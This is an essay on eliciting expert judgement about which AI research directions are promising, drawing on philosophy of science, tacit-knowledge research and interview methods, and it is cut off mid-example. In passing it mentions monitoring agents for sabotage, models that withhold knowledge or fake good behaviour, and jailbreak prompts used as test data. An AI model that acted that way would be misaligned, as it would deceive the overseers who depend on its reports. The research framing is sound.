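# Eliciting expert judgement about which AI research directions are promising

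## What it means to call a research direction promising

Expert elicitation means drawing out a specialist's judgement and recording it in a form other people can use. Engineers and climate scientists rely on it for quantities they cannot measure directly, such as the risk from a store of nuclear waste. Researchers, funders and mentors in AI have a related need, because they constantly judge which problems deserve work and often cannot fully explain why. They are usually judging a research direction, which is a problem together with a broad way of attacking it, larger than one experiment and smaller than a field. A direction is promising if it is worth working on now, given the value of success and how likely the work is to make progress.

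A funder might have $10 million to spend on AI safety over two years and two directions to choose between. Monitoring means building tools that watch AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks on a computer with little supervision) and flag dangerous behaviour. Eliciting latent knowledge means getting a model to reveal information it holds internally but leaves out of its answers. The funder asks two experienced researchers. Ruth would fund monitoring, and Daniel would fund latent knowledge. Both have chosen good directions in the past, but neither has a conclusive argument.

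### Worth believing and worth pursuing

Neither researcher has told the funder that a theory is true. Daniel may well expect every current method for eliciting latent knowledge to fail and still want the funder to support work on the problem. The philosopher Larry Laudan allowed for this kind of judgement in *Progress and Its Problems* (1977), where he distinguished accepting a theory from pursuing it. In *Rationally warranted promise*, Duerr and Fischer (2025) explain that acceptance depends on evidence and confirmation, while pursuit depends on whether an idea deserves further development and study. Philosophers use the term "context of pursuit" for the setting in which people ask the second question.

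A theory can be worth pursuing even when most of the evidence favors a rival. *Pursuit and Inquisitive Reasons* (Fleisher, 2022) gives the example of peptic ulcers, which doctors in 1980 agreed were caused by excess acid. Treatments based on that theory worked reasonably well, and a landmark 1954 study suggested that bacteria could not survive in the stomach. Barry Marshall and Robert Warren began working on a bacterial theory anyway, with a few encouraging results and most of the evidence against them. They later won the Nobel prize for this work. Fleisher argues that in 1980, before anyone knew whether they would succeed, it was reasonable for them to pursue the bacterial theory and also reasonable to believe the acid theory.

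Fleisher argues that it can be reasonable to work on a theory that is probably false, partly because the theory is testable. Most testable theories are false, so a theory's testability is very weak evidence that it is true. But it is a strong reason to run the test, because a negative result also moves the inquiry forward. Duerr and Fischer describe an extreme version from physics. Before 2012, physicists could argue for looking for the Higgs boson at the Large Hadron Collider because finding it and ruling it out would both be highly informative. Daniel might make a similar but weaker argument about latent knowledge, since a convincing demonstration that the leading methods cannot work would be worth having.

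A funder cannot judge new work by its results so far instead of asking researchers. *What Should We Do in Science?* (2022), an essay on a University of Turku blog, explains that a novel programme cannot have had much success before anybody develops it. Laudan proposed that it is rational to pursue a research tradition if it has been solving problems faster than its rivals. Von Eckardt (1990) criticised this rule in *Some Remarks on Laudan's Theory of Scientific Rationality*, and Duerr and Fischer use general relativity as a counterexample. Work on the theory stagnated from about 1925 to 1955 and then revived spectacularly. A physicist applying Laudan's rule in 1940 would have given up the theory, although slow progress may only mean that few people are working on a direction. Philosophers still dispute whether any better criteria exist, and in the meantime the funder has to rely on somebody's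 judgement.

### Importance, tractability and whose money it is

Discussions of promise are mostly about two quantities, importance and tractability. Importance is how much good it would do to solve the problem, and tractability is how much progress a given amount of money or effort would produce. Both are vague until someone specifies the units. *Expert Survey* (O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues, 2025) did so for AI safety and security research by asking specialists how far they agreed with two statements, on a scale from 1 to 5. The statement on importance was that solving an area's core challenges, and putting the solutions to use, would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm from AI, defined as more than 100 deaths or more than $10 billion in economic damage. The statement on tractability was that about $10 million of additional, targeted money over the next two years would bring significant,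 measurable advances.

They then multiplied the two average ratings and called the product "promise". Multiplying punishes lopsidedness. An area with ratings of 5 and 2 gets 10, while an area with 3.5 on both gets 12.25, though the two have the same sum. (The scale records how strongly people agree, so it has a ceiling. An area that would prevent ten times as much harm as another cannot score higher if both already get "strongly agree". The product is therefore some way from an expected value.)

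Monitoring of agents scored 4.67 for importance and 4.22 for tractability, for a promise score of 19.7 out of 25. Eliciting latent knowledge was in a group of eight areas that respondents rated as highly important but not tractable for a funder with about $10 million and two years. Our funder fits that description, so the survey results seem to support Ruth's view in our case. But O'Brien and colleagues warn that this framing disadvantages slow or expensive work, and they suggest that the eight areas need larger programmes running over more years.

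An example with invented numbers shows how budget and deadline can change which direction looks more promising. Suppose success in monitoring is worth 5 units of harm avoided and success in latent knowledge is worth 20. With $10 million over two years, the chances of success are 60% and 10%, so monitoring has the higher expected value, 3 against 2. With $100 million over ten years, the chances rise to 70% and 50%, and latent knowledge is well ahead, 10 against 3.5. The ranking reverses without anyone changing their mind about either direction. Duerr and Fischer use the same ingredients (the value of possible outcomes, their likelihood, and the cost), though they doubt that weighing them in practice usually reduces to a calculation.

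Whether a research direction is promising for a person or organization depends on their goals as much as on their budget. Šešelja, Kosolosky and Straßer write in *The Rationality of Scientific Reasoning in the Context of Pursuit* that working on X makes sense for Y exactly when the work serves Y's goals, Z. "Latent knowledge is promising" specifies X but not Y or Z. A university department that wants to understand how neural networks represent facts and a funder that wants fewer disasters by 2028 could therefore reach opposite verdicts about it without either making a mistake.

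Šešelja and colleagues also separate the person who makes the assessment from the Y on whose behalf she makes it. This matters when collecting expert opinions, because an expert can answer for the wrong Y without saying so. Suppose the funder had asked Ruth and Daniel what they find most worth working on. Ruth says that she should work on monitoring, and Daniel says that he should work on latent knowledge. These answers are compatible, since each may have the right skills for the direction they chose, and both may agree that the field needs both. On this account, a community can pursue several lines of work without disagreeing about which of them deserve it. Ruth and Daniel would disagree only if both were answering a question about the funder's $10 million.

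Ruth and Daniel may also talk past each other because they are judging different things. Lichtenstein (2021), in *(Mis)Understanding Scientific Disagreement*, distinguishes disagreement about which theory has succeeded from disagreement about which is worth pursuing. Ruth may doubt that current methods for eliciting latent knowledge work, and Daniel may agree completely but argue that this is why someone should look for better ones.

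Even if experts agreed on how to rank research directions, the funder would still have to work out which set of them to fund with the money available. Šešelja and colleagues imagine a case in which two theories, T1 and T3, tie for most promising and T2 comes a little behind. T3 would use the whole budget, while T1 and T2 together fit within it, so funding both T1 and T2 may well be the better choice.

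### Directions, proposals and next experiments

People can ask whether a research direction, a particular project or a day's work is worth doing. The funder choosing between monitoring and latent knowledge is choosing between directions. If the funder chooses monitoring, it will then have to judge specific proposals, such as one from a particular team to use a particular method for eighteen months at a cost of $900,000. A reviewer can think monitoring is the best direction in the field and still reject the proposal because the team has never built a monitoring tool. Once the work starts, someone has to decide each day what to run, such as whether to test the monitor on agents whose sabotage the team has scripted or first find out why it raised forty false alarms the day before.

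Fischer (2025), in *The Pursuitworthiness of Experiments*, argues that experiments need their own context of pursuit, in which researchers judge what an experiment would teach, how likely it is to succeed and whether anyone can carry it out. Similar considerations apply to choosing a research direction. But the next experiment can depend on details of last week's work, and its result may arrive by the evening, whereas researchers choosing a direction have to guess where a field will be in several years and may never get feedback.

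Studies of expert judgement differ in the size of what is being judged, but often describe their results in the same words. O'Brien and colleagues collected ratings of whole research areas. Peer reviewers at a funding agency score individual proposals. Anthropic's comparison of its models with its own researchers concerns the next step within a working session. A person or model could be excellent at judging next steps and very poor at judging whole areas, so a good result at one size should not count as a good result at the others until somebody has checked.

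People in AI tend to cover all of them with the phrase "research taste", meaning a researcher's ability to choose good problems, approaches and next steps before the results are in. *Research Taste*, a page on LessWrong, a discussion site where many AI safety researchers publish, defines it as "the intuition that guides researchers towards productive lines of inquiry". The word "intuition" implies that the ability works by feel. That may be true, but a researcher who chose equally well by following a written checklist would have the ability too. It is an open question how much of taste could be written into such a checklist.

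### When experts agree and when they are right

Suppose the funder now asks twenty researchers, and sixteen prefer monitoring. This result measures how much the researchers agree. It may be some evidence that monitoring is the better bet, but it isn't strong evidence.

Inter-rater agreement is how often two experts who judge the same items independently give the same answer. Predictive accuracy is how often a judgement matches what later happened. Both are easiest to see in a pairwise comparison, a question that shows two options and asks which is better. If two people answer by tossing fair coins, they will agree 50% of the time, and each will pick the better option 50% of the time. The two measures are different, but both have a chance level of 50%, so a result of 60% on either is modest.

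Agreement between experts is only loosely connected to their accuracy. Suppose two experts agree on 60% of the pairs they judge, and each pair has one right answer. On the other 40%, exactly one of them is right, so their average accuracy there is 50%. On the 60% where they agree, they could both be right every time or both be wrong every time. Their average accuracy overall could therefore be anywhere from 20% to 80%. Low agreement limits how accurate experts can be on average, but high agreement doesn't guarantee that they are accurate. Middling agreement also doesn't show that experts are guessing. Two people who are each right 70% of the time, with unrelated errors, will agree on only 58% of the pairs (0.7 × 0.7 for both right, plus 0.3 × 0.3 for both wrong).

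Experts' errors are often related, because people in a field read the same papers and train under the same supervisors. When Alfred Wegener proposed continental drift in the 1910s, a number of earth scientists thought the theory was false and, as Šešelja and colleagues note, not worth pursuing. Those scientists would have agreed closely if polled. O'Brien and colleagues use the spread of ratings to show where their respondents agree, which is useful, but respondents who agree may still be wrong.

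It would be better to measure accuracy, but that is much harder. If the funder takes Ruth's advice, in five years there will be results from the monitoring work but none from the latent-knowledge project, because it won't have been funded. Researchers who want to score experts usually use a measurable proxy for promise, such as citations, conference acceptance or benchmark scores. But an expert can be good at predicting citations and bad at identifying the work that would have prevented a disaster.

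### Who wants the judgement recorded

Funders are the obvious users of these judgements, and mentors are another group. O'Brien and colleagues wrote for funders and policymakers. The LessWrong page collects posts in which alignment researchers explain how they choose projects, and one on what mentors value in junior researchers. A student can use a half-finished explanation because she can ask what it meant, but a funder comparing a hundred areas needs answers that can be compared.

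Since 2025, people training AI systems to do research have been a third kind of customer for these judgements. That autumn, OpenAI announced the goal of building an automated "research intern" by September 2026, and it reported in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had reached this goal by its own measurements. The intern carries out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI's next target is an automated AI researcher by March 2028. A system that chooses its own tasks will need to get this judgement from somewhere, and recorded human choices are one possible source.

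For the present, both OpenAI and Anthropic describe choosing problems as mostly human work. OpenAI writes that people still set its research priorities and judge which ideas to pursue. It sorts the work of AI research into six phases, the first of which is "Decide", and reports that high-level planning makes up a minimal share of the text its coding agents produce. (That last figure is weaker evidence than it looks. A decision to drop a project takes one sentence, and the code for the project takes thousands of lines.)

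Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, from June 2026, describes how the company's employees take on more open-ended work as they gain experience. They start with specified tasks, such as fixing a broken export button. Later they get a goal and devise the method, and eventually they decide which problems are worth working on. The company's models have progressed through much of this sequence. In one project, Claude agents had to find ways for a weaker model to supervise a stronger one. The agents recovered 97% of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and that of the strong model trained on correct answers, while two human researchers recovered about 23% in roughly a week. The agents designed every experiment, but humans had chosen the problem and written the scoring rubric, and the result did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models.

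Anthropic says that humans have a comparative advantage "for now" in research taste, which includes deciding which problems matter. It also suggests, on evidence it describes as early and narrow, that models may acquire this taste in time, as they have acquired other abilities they once lacked.

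## Why some of the judgement may resist being put into words

Suppose the funder asks Ruth why she would spend the $10 million on monitoring. She says that companies could be using the tools within a year, that several teams are ready to start, and that AI agents already do work where sabotage would matter. The funder points out that all of this is true of a direction she turned down last month. Ruth agrees, thinks about it, and says the other one looked like a dead end. She is confident of this but can't say much more about why.

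People in AI would put this down to research taste. Philosophers might say that Ruth's knowledge is tacit, meaning that she uses it without having put it into words, and perhaps couldn't. But they could mean at least four different things by this:

1. Ruth has further reasons and hasn't stated them yet.
2. Ruth can't state her reasons, though somebody else might manage it.
3. Nobody could state her reasons as rules for another person to follow.
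4. There are no general reasons to state. Whatever makes monitoring promising is peculiar to monitoring, and knowing it would not help with the next choice.

The funder should respond differently in each case. If Ruth could state her reasons but hasn't yet, a longer interview will help. If she can't state them, the funder should give more weight to her choices than to her explanations. If nobody could write the rules down, a student might still learn her judgement by working beside her, and a model trained on her choices might reproduce it. If there are no general reasons at all, even a perfect record of her past choices won't help with new ones.

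### Reasons that nobody has stated yet

The sociologist Harry Collins has spent much of his career watching physicists try to repeat one another's experiments. In one case, a team led by Vladimir Braginsky at Moscow State University spent twenty years measuring how slowly vibrations die away in sapphire. Western scientists had trouble getting the same results and doubted them until they and the Russian scientists made the measurements together. Part of the trouble lay in details that scientists tend to leave out of their papers, such as how to grease the thread that held the crystal.

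In *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge* (2010), Collins sorts tacit knowledge by what keeps people from stating it. People could state relational tacit knowledge but don't, because of their relations with each other or the work it would take. Somatic tacit knowledge, such as how to balance on a bicycle, depends on the human body and brain. Collective tacit knowledge belongs to a society, and people learn it by taking part, as they learn the unwritten rules of their language. Collins thinks the collective kind is the only one we don't know how to make explicit.

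A good deal of what a mentor knows about research looks relational. Suppose Ruth has steered a student away from a project. She may know that another lab is about to publish the same result, but have promised to keep quiet. She may remember forty failed experiments that would take her a month to write up. She may be able to explain the trouble only by pointing at a curve on a screen. It may never have occurred to her to mention that the standard dataset is full of errors, since everyone she works with already knows. Collins has a category for each of these. He calls the dataset case mismatched saliences, where one person doesn't realise what the other needs to hear. The right question would bring out most of this knowledge.

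People can sometimes state somatic knowledge too. In *Personal Knowledge* (1958), Michael Polanyi, a chemist turned philosopher whose work started much of this discussion, gives a rule for balancing a bicycle. For a given angle of imbalance, the rider should steer into a curve whose sharpness is inversely proportional to the square of the speed. The rule is no use to a learner, who would fall before finishing the calculation. Collins points out that someone riding in very weak gravity would topple slowly enough to follow it. The obstacle is the speed at which people think, and a machine can balance a bicycle by calculating.

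One might reply that Ruth could answer any single question about her judgement and still never finish explaining it. She doesn't know which parts of her knowledge the funder lacks, and the funder doesn't know what to ask. Each answer also relies on terms and comparisons that need explaining. So a large part of her judgement might never be stated, although she could state any particular part of it.

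To find out how much of Ruth's judgement is merely unstated, someone could question her for several days and give the record to a capable newcomer at intervals. Each time, the newcomer and Ruth would separately judge the same fresh set of projects. If their judgements keep getting closer, Ruth had reasons and just needed time to state them. If the gap stops shrinking while she is still answering questions, what remains of it has some other cause.

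### Reasons their holder cannot reach

Polanyi begins *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) from the fact that "we can know more than we can tell". His first example is that we can pick out a friend's face among a million others but usually can't say how.

Polanyi then considers an objection that matters for any method of elicitation, which is that people might be able to communicate this knowledge if given suitable means. The police, for example, had witnesses build a good likeness of a face by picking matching noses, mouths and other features from a large collection of pictures. Polanyi answers that the witnesses still knew more than they could tell before the police brought out the pictures. He adds that witnesses can use the pictures only by matching them to the face they remember, and that they can't tell how they do the matching.

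Both of these points seem right, but the police still get their likeness. A funder who gets a usable record of Ruth's judgement by showing her pairs of projects doesn't need to know how she compares them. Polanyi's answer shows that some knowledge stays tacit during elicitation, but that doesn't mean elicitation fails.

Polanyi explains the face case by saying that we attend from some things to others. We rely on our awareness of the features to attend to the face, so we can identify the face but can't specify its features. If a pianist shifts her attention from the music to her fingers, she gets confused and may have to stop. Ruth may be in a similar position. She attends from many details of a project to its promise, and when the funder asks about the details, she has to attend to them directly, which she doesn't do when she judges.

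More worryingly, Ruth may answer the question fluently and get it wrong. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) collects evidence that people do this. In one study, 52 shoppers looked at four identical pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a row and said which was the best quality. 40% chose the pair on the far right and only 12% the one on the far left. None of them mentioned position when explaining their choice, and when interviewers asked whether it might have made a difference, nearly all of them denied it.

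Nisbett and Wilson also describe an older experiment by Norman Maier that is closer to research. Two cords hung from a ceiling, too far apart for anyone to hold one and reach the other, and Maier asked people to tie them together. The solution he had in mind was to tie a weight to one cord and swing it. When people were stuck, he brushed against a cord as if by accident, making it swing a little. They then typically found the solution within a minute. When asked how they had found it, they said things like "it just dawned on me", and one psychology professor described an image of monkeys swinging from trees. Even after persistent questioning, slightly less than a third said they had used the hint.

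Nisbett and Wilson think that people explain their judgements by consulting general theories about what would plausibly cause them, rather than by observing the actual causes. In another of the studies they report, people read a file about a job applicant and rated her on several qualities, while the experimenters varied what the file contained. The readers then reported how much each fact had influenced them. For most of the qualities, their reports didn't match the influence that the experimenters measured, but did match the guesses of outsiders who had only heard a description of the set-up. The exception was intelligence, where the readers' reports were accurate. If Ruth is like these readers, a well-informed colleague might have been able to give the same account of why she chose monitoring without asking her.

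Other psychologists objected that the questions were unfair, because a shopper who chooses once from one row of stockings can't observe an effect of position that only shows up across many shoppers. K. Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon argued in *Verbal Reports as Data* (1980) that the timing and wording of the question matter a great deal. People who think aloud during a task report what they are attending to at that moment, and these reports tend to fit what they do next. People who explain afterwards why they did something often have to infer the reason.

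This objection considerably weakens the case against self-reports from Nisbett and Wilson's results, and it is a good reason to record researchers' thoughts while they choose. But it only supports reports of what passes through a person's attention. Maier's subjects might have talked aloud throughout without mentioning the hint, because most of them seem not to have noticed using it.

When an expert can't describe what she is doing, someone else may be able to. In 1985 the Japanese company Matsushita was developing a home bread-making machine and couldn't get it to knead dough properly. Ikuko Tanaka, who worked on the software, apprenticed herself to the head baker of an Osaka hotel reputed to make the best bread in the city. After imitating him for some time, she noticed that he twisted the dough as well as stretching it. Her observation put the knowledge in a form that people who had never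 made bread could discuss, though the engineers needed another year of trial and error to build a prototype that stretched and twisted the dough.

An experiment could show how much of this applies to research. Ruth would rate a set of short proposals that vary one feature at a time, such as a famous laboratory's name, a fashionable method or a confident tone, which would show how much each feature changes her ratings. She would then estimate the effect of each feature, and a colleague who has never seen her ratings would guess at the same effects. If her estimates are closer to the measurements than her colleague's guesses are, she has some access to her reasons. If the two are equally far off, the funder should prefer the measurements.

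### Sensing a problem before anyone can solve it

Polanyi has another argument, specifically about choosing what to work on, which starts from a puzzle in Plato's *Meno*. Searching seems unnecessary if you already know what you are looking for, and impossible if you don't, because you wouldn't recognise it if you found it. Plato's solution, which few people have accepted, was that we are remembering what we knew in past lives.

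Polanyi thinks that the puzzle is unanswerable if all knowledge is explicit. But people do find good problems and solve them, so they must know something about the solution that they can't yet put into words. He thinks that seeing a problem means sensing that some facts fit together in a way nobody has yet worked out. The problem is good if this sense is correct, and original if nobody else has it. His example is the Copernicans, who insisted for 140 years before Newton that the earth really goes round the sun, and that their theory was more than a convenient way to calculate the planets' positions. Polanyi thinks they had a kind of foreknowledge of the discoveries their theory would lead to.

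If this is right, Ruth has difficulty explaining her judgement because part of what she is responding to is a discovery that nobody has made yet, not because her introspection has failed. Nobody could describe the discovery for her now, but once somebody makes it, everyone can say what made the problem promising.

Herbert Simon replied in 1976 that the puzzle has a much more ordinary solution. Someone can know exactly what would count as an answer without having it. Goldbach's conjecture, for example, is that every even number above two is the sum of two primes. Anyone can say what a counterexample would be and check whether a given number is one, though nobody has found one. A search needs only a way to produce candidates and a way to test them, and both can be fully explicit.

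Simon's reply decisively answers Plato, but it doesn't address the more interesting half of Polanyi's claim. Mathematicians can state any number of clear, testable conjectures, and almost none of them are worth ten years of work. Daniel can say what would count as success in eliciting latent knowledge, but that doesn't explain why he expects one approach to make progress and another to stall.

Polanyi's argument also doesn't show that such a sense is reliable. People who spent their lives on perpetual motion presumably had it too, and Polanyi concedes that an anticipation of a discovery may turn out to be a delusion. One could test it by asking researchers to rate directions in advance and give all the reasons they can, then having somebody else rate the same directions using only those reasons. If the researchers' own ratings predict success better, the unexplained part of their judgement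 is adding useful information. If the stated reasons alone predict success as well or better, the unexplained part was probably noise.

### What people learn from examples and can't write as rules

W. I. B. Beveridge, a professor of animal pathology at Cambridge, described scientific taste in *The Art of Scientific Investigation*, which Popova quotes at length in *On Scientific Taste*. He wrote that a person with taste feels that a line of work is worth following, "perhaps without knowing why", and that only the results can show how reliable the feeling is. He compared it to writing, where we rarely check a sentence by analysing its grammar because long training lets us feel whether it is right.

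Most speakers can't state the rules of grammar they follow, but linguists have written down many of them. Similarly, Ruth's judgement may follow rules even though she judges by feel.

Thomas Kuhn gave a reason to think that some of this judgement can't be put into words. *Pursuitworthiness in the scheme of futures* (Virmajoki, 2023) quotes his definition of a paradigm as an achievement that for a time supplies a community with "model problems and solutions". Kuhn noticed that physics students often read a chapter, understand it, and then can't do the problems at the end. They know that force equals mass times acceleration, but the law takes a different form for a falling stone and for a pendulum, and the chapter contains no rule for finding the form that fits a new case. Students learn to find it by working through examples until they see a new problem as resembling one they have already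 solved. Kuhn used Polanyi's phrase "tacit knowledge" for what people learn this way, by doing science.

Research advice takes judgement to apply. "Work on neglected problems" is good advice, but a problem may be neglected because nobody has noticed it or because competent people have tried it and given up. A rule for telling these cases apart would also take judgement to apply. Polanyi called such advice maxims, and thought that only people who already have some of the skill can use them.

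Written rules can still help even if following them takes skill, as recipes help cooks. A rule could improve a newcomer's choices a good deal while leaving some work to judgement. The word "rule" is also ambiguous. Language models use natural language fluently, though nobody wrote out its rules for them, which challenges the view that collective knowledge passes only between members of a society. A model trained on Ruth's choices might likewise reproduce preferences she has never stated. It would in a sense contain her rules, as billions of numbers, but the funder couldn't read or dispute them.

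A fair test would have experts write the best guide they can, then compare three groups of newcomers on new cases: those with the guide, those who have studied worked examples, and those with neither. Kuhn is right about research taste if the examples help and no guide ever matches them, but he is wrong if a guide works as well as the examples.

### Whether there are general reasons to state

Philosophers have proposed several general reasons for pursuing an idea. Laudan's was how quickly a research tradition solves problems. *What Should We Do in Science?* reproduces Jamie Shaw's list of seven more. Laurie Anne Whitt asks whether an idea is empirically fertile and conceptually viable. Dunja Šešelja and Christian Straßer look for potential explanatory power, potential consistency, dense inferential connections and a programme for further work. Peter Achinstein requires that scientists be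 justified in asking certain questions, in setting conditions on the answers, and in believing that the idea supplies answers that meet those conditions.

Šešelja and colleagues note that a theory's failures to explain things count for less in such criteria than in a decision to accept it. They also show that if one theory does better on one criterion and its rival on another, and nobody ranks the criteria, neither is ahead. Ruth and Daniel could agree that monitoring is more tractable and latent knowledge more important, and still have no agreed way to weigh tractability against importance. Similarly, Kuhn argued that scientists choosing between theories can share values such as accuracy and simplicity but weigh them differently. In such cases, people have general reasons for a choice without a general rule for combining them.

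Shaw's challenge, drawn from Paul Feyerabend, goes further. As Virmajoki reports it, critics usually judge a new idea by whether it fits accepted knowledge, but Galileo's programme didn't fit the accepted knowledge of his time in any meaningful sense, so this criterion could have stopped it. Successful research can also overturn the standards used to assess it. The right standards would then be the ones that exist afterwards, and we could identify research worth pursuing only in retrospect. Alasdair MacIntyre similarly argued that nobody can predict a radically new concept, because describing it in advance would already be inventing it.

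Shaw doesn't reject criteria everywhere, and looks for contexts in which they can make inquiry more efficient. Virmajoki reports that Shaw thinks people can predict aspects of science's future with some success in some of these contexts. Urgency may be one factor, since *Revisiting the Basic/Applied Science Distinction* (Shaw 2022) argues, using research on the climate refugee crisis as its case, that the line between basic and applied science holds up only for urgent science. Shaw also allows that criteria of significance may vary between fields and periods, in which case records of expert judgement would need to be dated.

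The challenge plausibly applies more strongly to Daniel than to Ruth. A good monitor catches sabotage and raises few false alarms, and two years of research are unlikely to change that standard. Work on latent knowledge, however, might change what researchers mean when they say a model knows something, which would also change their standard of success.

Virmajoki replies that radical change in science is an assumption, and that a funder needn't predict results. Nobody knows whether fusion power will be commercially useful, but people can judge that an expensive experiment has a good chance of settling the question. That is a general reason to do the experiment even though its outcome is unknown. In *Sins of inquiry* (2022), DiMarco and Khalifa treat pursuits as subject to norms for asking and answering questions, and criticise those that break them. A reviewer could use such norms to fault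 a proposal without a formula for how promising it is.

Galileo's case shows that a criterion can fail, so funders shouldn't reject a programme on one criterion alone. It doesn't show that criteria are useless on average. To establish that, we would need to know how many programmes clashed with accepted knowledge and came to nothing, and history books mostly leave those out. A proper test would sample failures as well as successes, score each using only what people knew at the time, and check whether the same criteria separate them in several fields. If criteria work in some fields but not others, the reasons for judging a programme promising are specific to the field. Feyerabend's conclusion becomes much more plausible if the criteria don't work in any field.

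### Whether outsiders can recognise good alignment work

Claims about tacit knowledge also affect who controls research funding, because if only insiders can recognise promising work, outsiders have little basis for directing it. Polanyi argued that the sciences should be free to pursue their own aims, and Shaw quotes him in the debate over that freedom. Shaw's thesis, *A Pluralism Worth Having*, connects tacit knowledge to how communities distribute funds and to the role of peer review.

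Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), makes a strong version of this claim about alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend. In MIRI's *AGI Ruin*, he writes that the field has no "recognition function" for telling real progress from the appearance of it. He thinks the field attracts people who choose problems on which they can appear to succeed, and that a billion dollars would produce mostly noise. He says brilliant people from other fields wouldn't solve this, because they "cannot tell the difference between good and bad work". He says funders can't either, unless he is there to evaluate everything. MIRI's revised version keeps the claim about the recognition function and drops the passage about outside talent and funders.

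He says his own ability to notice lethal difficulties is opaque to him and that he doesn't know how to train it into others, so he has tacit knowledge but can't state the reasons behind it. He also writes that words only trace our real thoughts, and that no dataset can hold what lies underneath. He clearly believes in general reasons, since the document is a long list of them, but he thinks someone could read the list, agree with all of it, and still not have been able to write it.

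His evidence is thin. He points out that nobody else had written such a list, but other researchers may have thought it wasn't a priority. His argument about fields with quick feedback is better. A mathematician or engineer finds out fairly soon whether an idea works, and success in those fields may not carry over to one where nobody finds out for years.

The opposing view is that taste is an ordinary skill. Beveridge thought people have it to different degrees and can cultivate it, for example by reading about how others made discoveries. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, also treats it as trainable. A mentor who can't explain her judgement may still pass it on by correcting a student's choices, much as people learn to write well from an editor who can't state a theory of style.

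Choosing experiments differs from choosing research directions mainly in the feedback researchers get. A researcher can learn from hundreds of choices of experiment in a year, but may never find out whether a choice of direction was right. Researchers may therefore be able to train their taste in experiments but find it much harder to train their taste in directions. A student might learn her mentor's preferences about directions without either of them knowing whether those preferences are any good.

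Part of Yudkowsky's claim can be tested now. Researchers he respects, capable outsiders, and students before and after training could separately rate the same anonymous pieces of alignment work. If the researchers agreed with each other and the outsiders didn't agree with them, the researchers would share some ability that the outsiders lack. If training closed the gap for students, that ability would be teachable. Neither result would show that the researchers were right, because that depends on how the work turns out.

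Yudkowsky has a little more hope for promising to pay large sums afterwards to anyone who produces good work. Funders then wouldn't have to predict which work will be good. They would still need someone who could recognise good work once it was done, and he thinks the field doesn't have such people either.

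## Recording how one researcher chooses: interviews, written accounts and exercises

If the funder asks Ruth how she chooses research directions, she will probably give advice that takes judgement to apply, like "work on neglected problems". The funder would do better to ask about one choice she made. She may remember the facts she had at the time and what else she could have done, even if she has no theory of how she chooses.

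### Interviewing a researcher about one decision

The psychologist Gary Klein and his colleagues built an interview around this idea in the 1980s, while studying fire commanders for the US Army. They called it the critical decision method. Klein and MacGregor (1988) explain how to run the interview in *Knowledge Elicitation of Recognition-Primed Decision Making*.

The interviewer first helps the expert pick a real, fairly recent and unusual decision that a less experienced person might well have got wrong. Experts handle routine cases automatically and have little to say about them, and in a completely new kind of case they are novices too. Klein and MacGregor therefore look for cases in between, which are challenging but still draw on the expert's experience. They usually ask for an incident from the last three months, though they found that people still remember vivid incidents well after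 a year or more.

The expert then tells the whole story while the interviewer mostly listens. Together they go back over it and build a timeline of what happened and what the expert knew at each point, which helps to clear up gaps and contradictions. The interviewer marks the turning points on the timeline. These are moments when the expert's view of the situation changed, as when a fire commander realises that he can't put the fire out and has to evacuate the building, or when she could have acted differently. The alternative may be something that never occurred to her but would have tempted a beginner.

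The detailed questions come last, and the interviewer asks them about each turning point. For a researcher they might be:

- What did you notice, and how far did you trust it?
- Did it remind you of an earlier project?
- What else could you have done, and why didn't you?
- Where would a new PhD student have gone wrong?
- What information did you want and not have?
- What would have changed your mind?

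Ruth told the funder that a direction looked like a dead end but couldn't say much more. Suppose an interviewer asks her about the week she first thought so. She remembers a workshop where three groups presented results, all on the same toy dataset, and another line of work that had stalled in the same way five years earlier. She says a student would have counted three groups and concluded that the area was thriving. She also says that one result on a real AI agent would have changed her mind. The funder now has a reason that other people can check and a question to ask about other directions.

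Klein's interviews also suggest that experts often don't compare options. The fire commanders rarely reported considering more than one at a time. They recognised a situation as typical, thought of the usual response, and sometimes imagined carrying it out before giving the order. One commander, who had to rescue an unconscious woman from an overpass, thought of the usual harness and saw that it wouldn't work. He rejected a second piece of equipment, then thought of a ladder belt, pictured it working and used it, without comparing the three. If Ruth chose monitoring this way, she never compared it with latent knowledge, and if the funder asks why she preferred it, she may invent a comparison to be helpful.

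(Researchers may compare more than fire commanders do. Klein, Calderwood and MacGregor (1989), in *Critical decision method for eliciting knowledge*, describe the method as one for settings with high time pressure, a lot of information and changing conditions. Someone choosing a research direction has plenty of information and changing conditions, but usually has weeks to think.)

In a study of paramedics, the interviewers listed the signs by which experienced staff recognise heart attack victims, even before the standard symptoms appear, and the list became the basis for a training video. *A Knowledge Elicitation Techniques for Educational Development* describes a study of programmers expert at debugging complex systems. Debugging is closer to research than firefighting is, because a good debugger has to choose the next test.

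The obvious weakness is hindsight, because Ruth knows what has happened since the workshop and may remember her doubts as earlier and firmer than they were. Klein and MacGregor warn that people recall vivid and recent events too readily, and that an interviewer's framework can make an incomplete account look complete. They also found it particularly hard to elicit the cues behind decisions made by recognition, which experts find hardest to explain. Old emails, drafts and experiment logs would help establish what a researcher knew on each date.

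Choosing which incidents to ask about is also a problem. Klein and MacGregor look for cases that went well because of the expert's skill, though they ask about errors too. A fire commander finds out the same day whether the building burned down. But if Ruth's supposed dead end stays unfunded, an interviewer who asks her for an example of a successful rejection has to take her word that she was right.

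### Google DeepMind and sparse autoencoders

Researchers sometimes publish their reasons for changing direction, and an interviewer can then check the published account against the interview questions to see what it explains and what it leaves out. In March 2025 Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team, which studies what goes on inside neural networks, announced that it was giving lower priority to research on sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a neural network that describes another network's internal activity as a combination of a few "latents" from a large dictionary. Researchers hoped that each latent would correspond to one concept used by the network being studied.

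The announcement by Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues gives enough detail for a rough timeline. The team had worked extensively on autoencoders, but nobody had a list of a model's true concepts to check them against. The team reasoned that if autoencoders could ever help with something ambitious, such as catching a model that fakes good behaviour, they should already be useful for something. The researchers chose the task of spotting prompts in which a user intends harm. To make it harder, they tested on jailbreaks (wording meant to get round a model's refusals) that hadn't appeared in training. They compared autoencoders with a linear probe, a simple classifier that learns from labelled examples to predict the answer directly from the model's activity.

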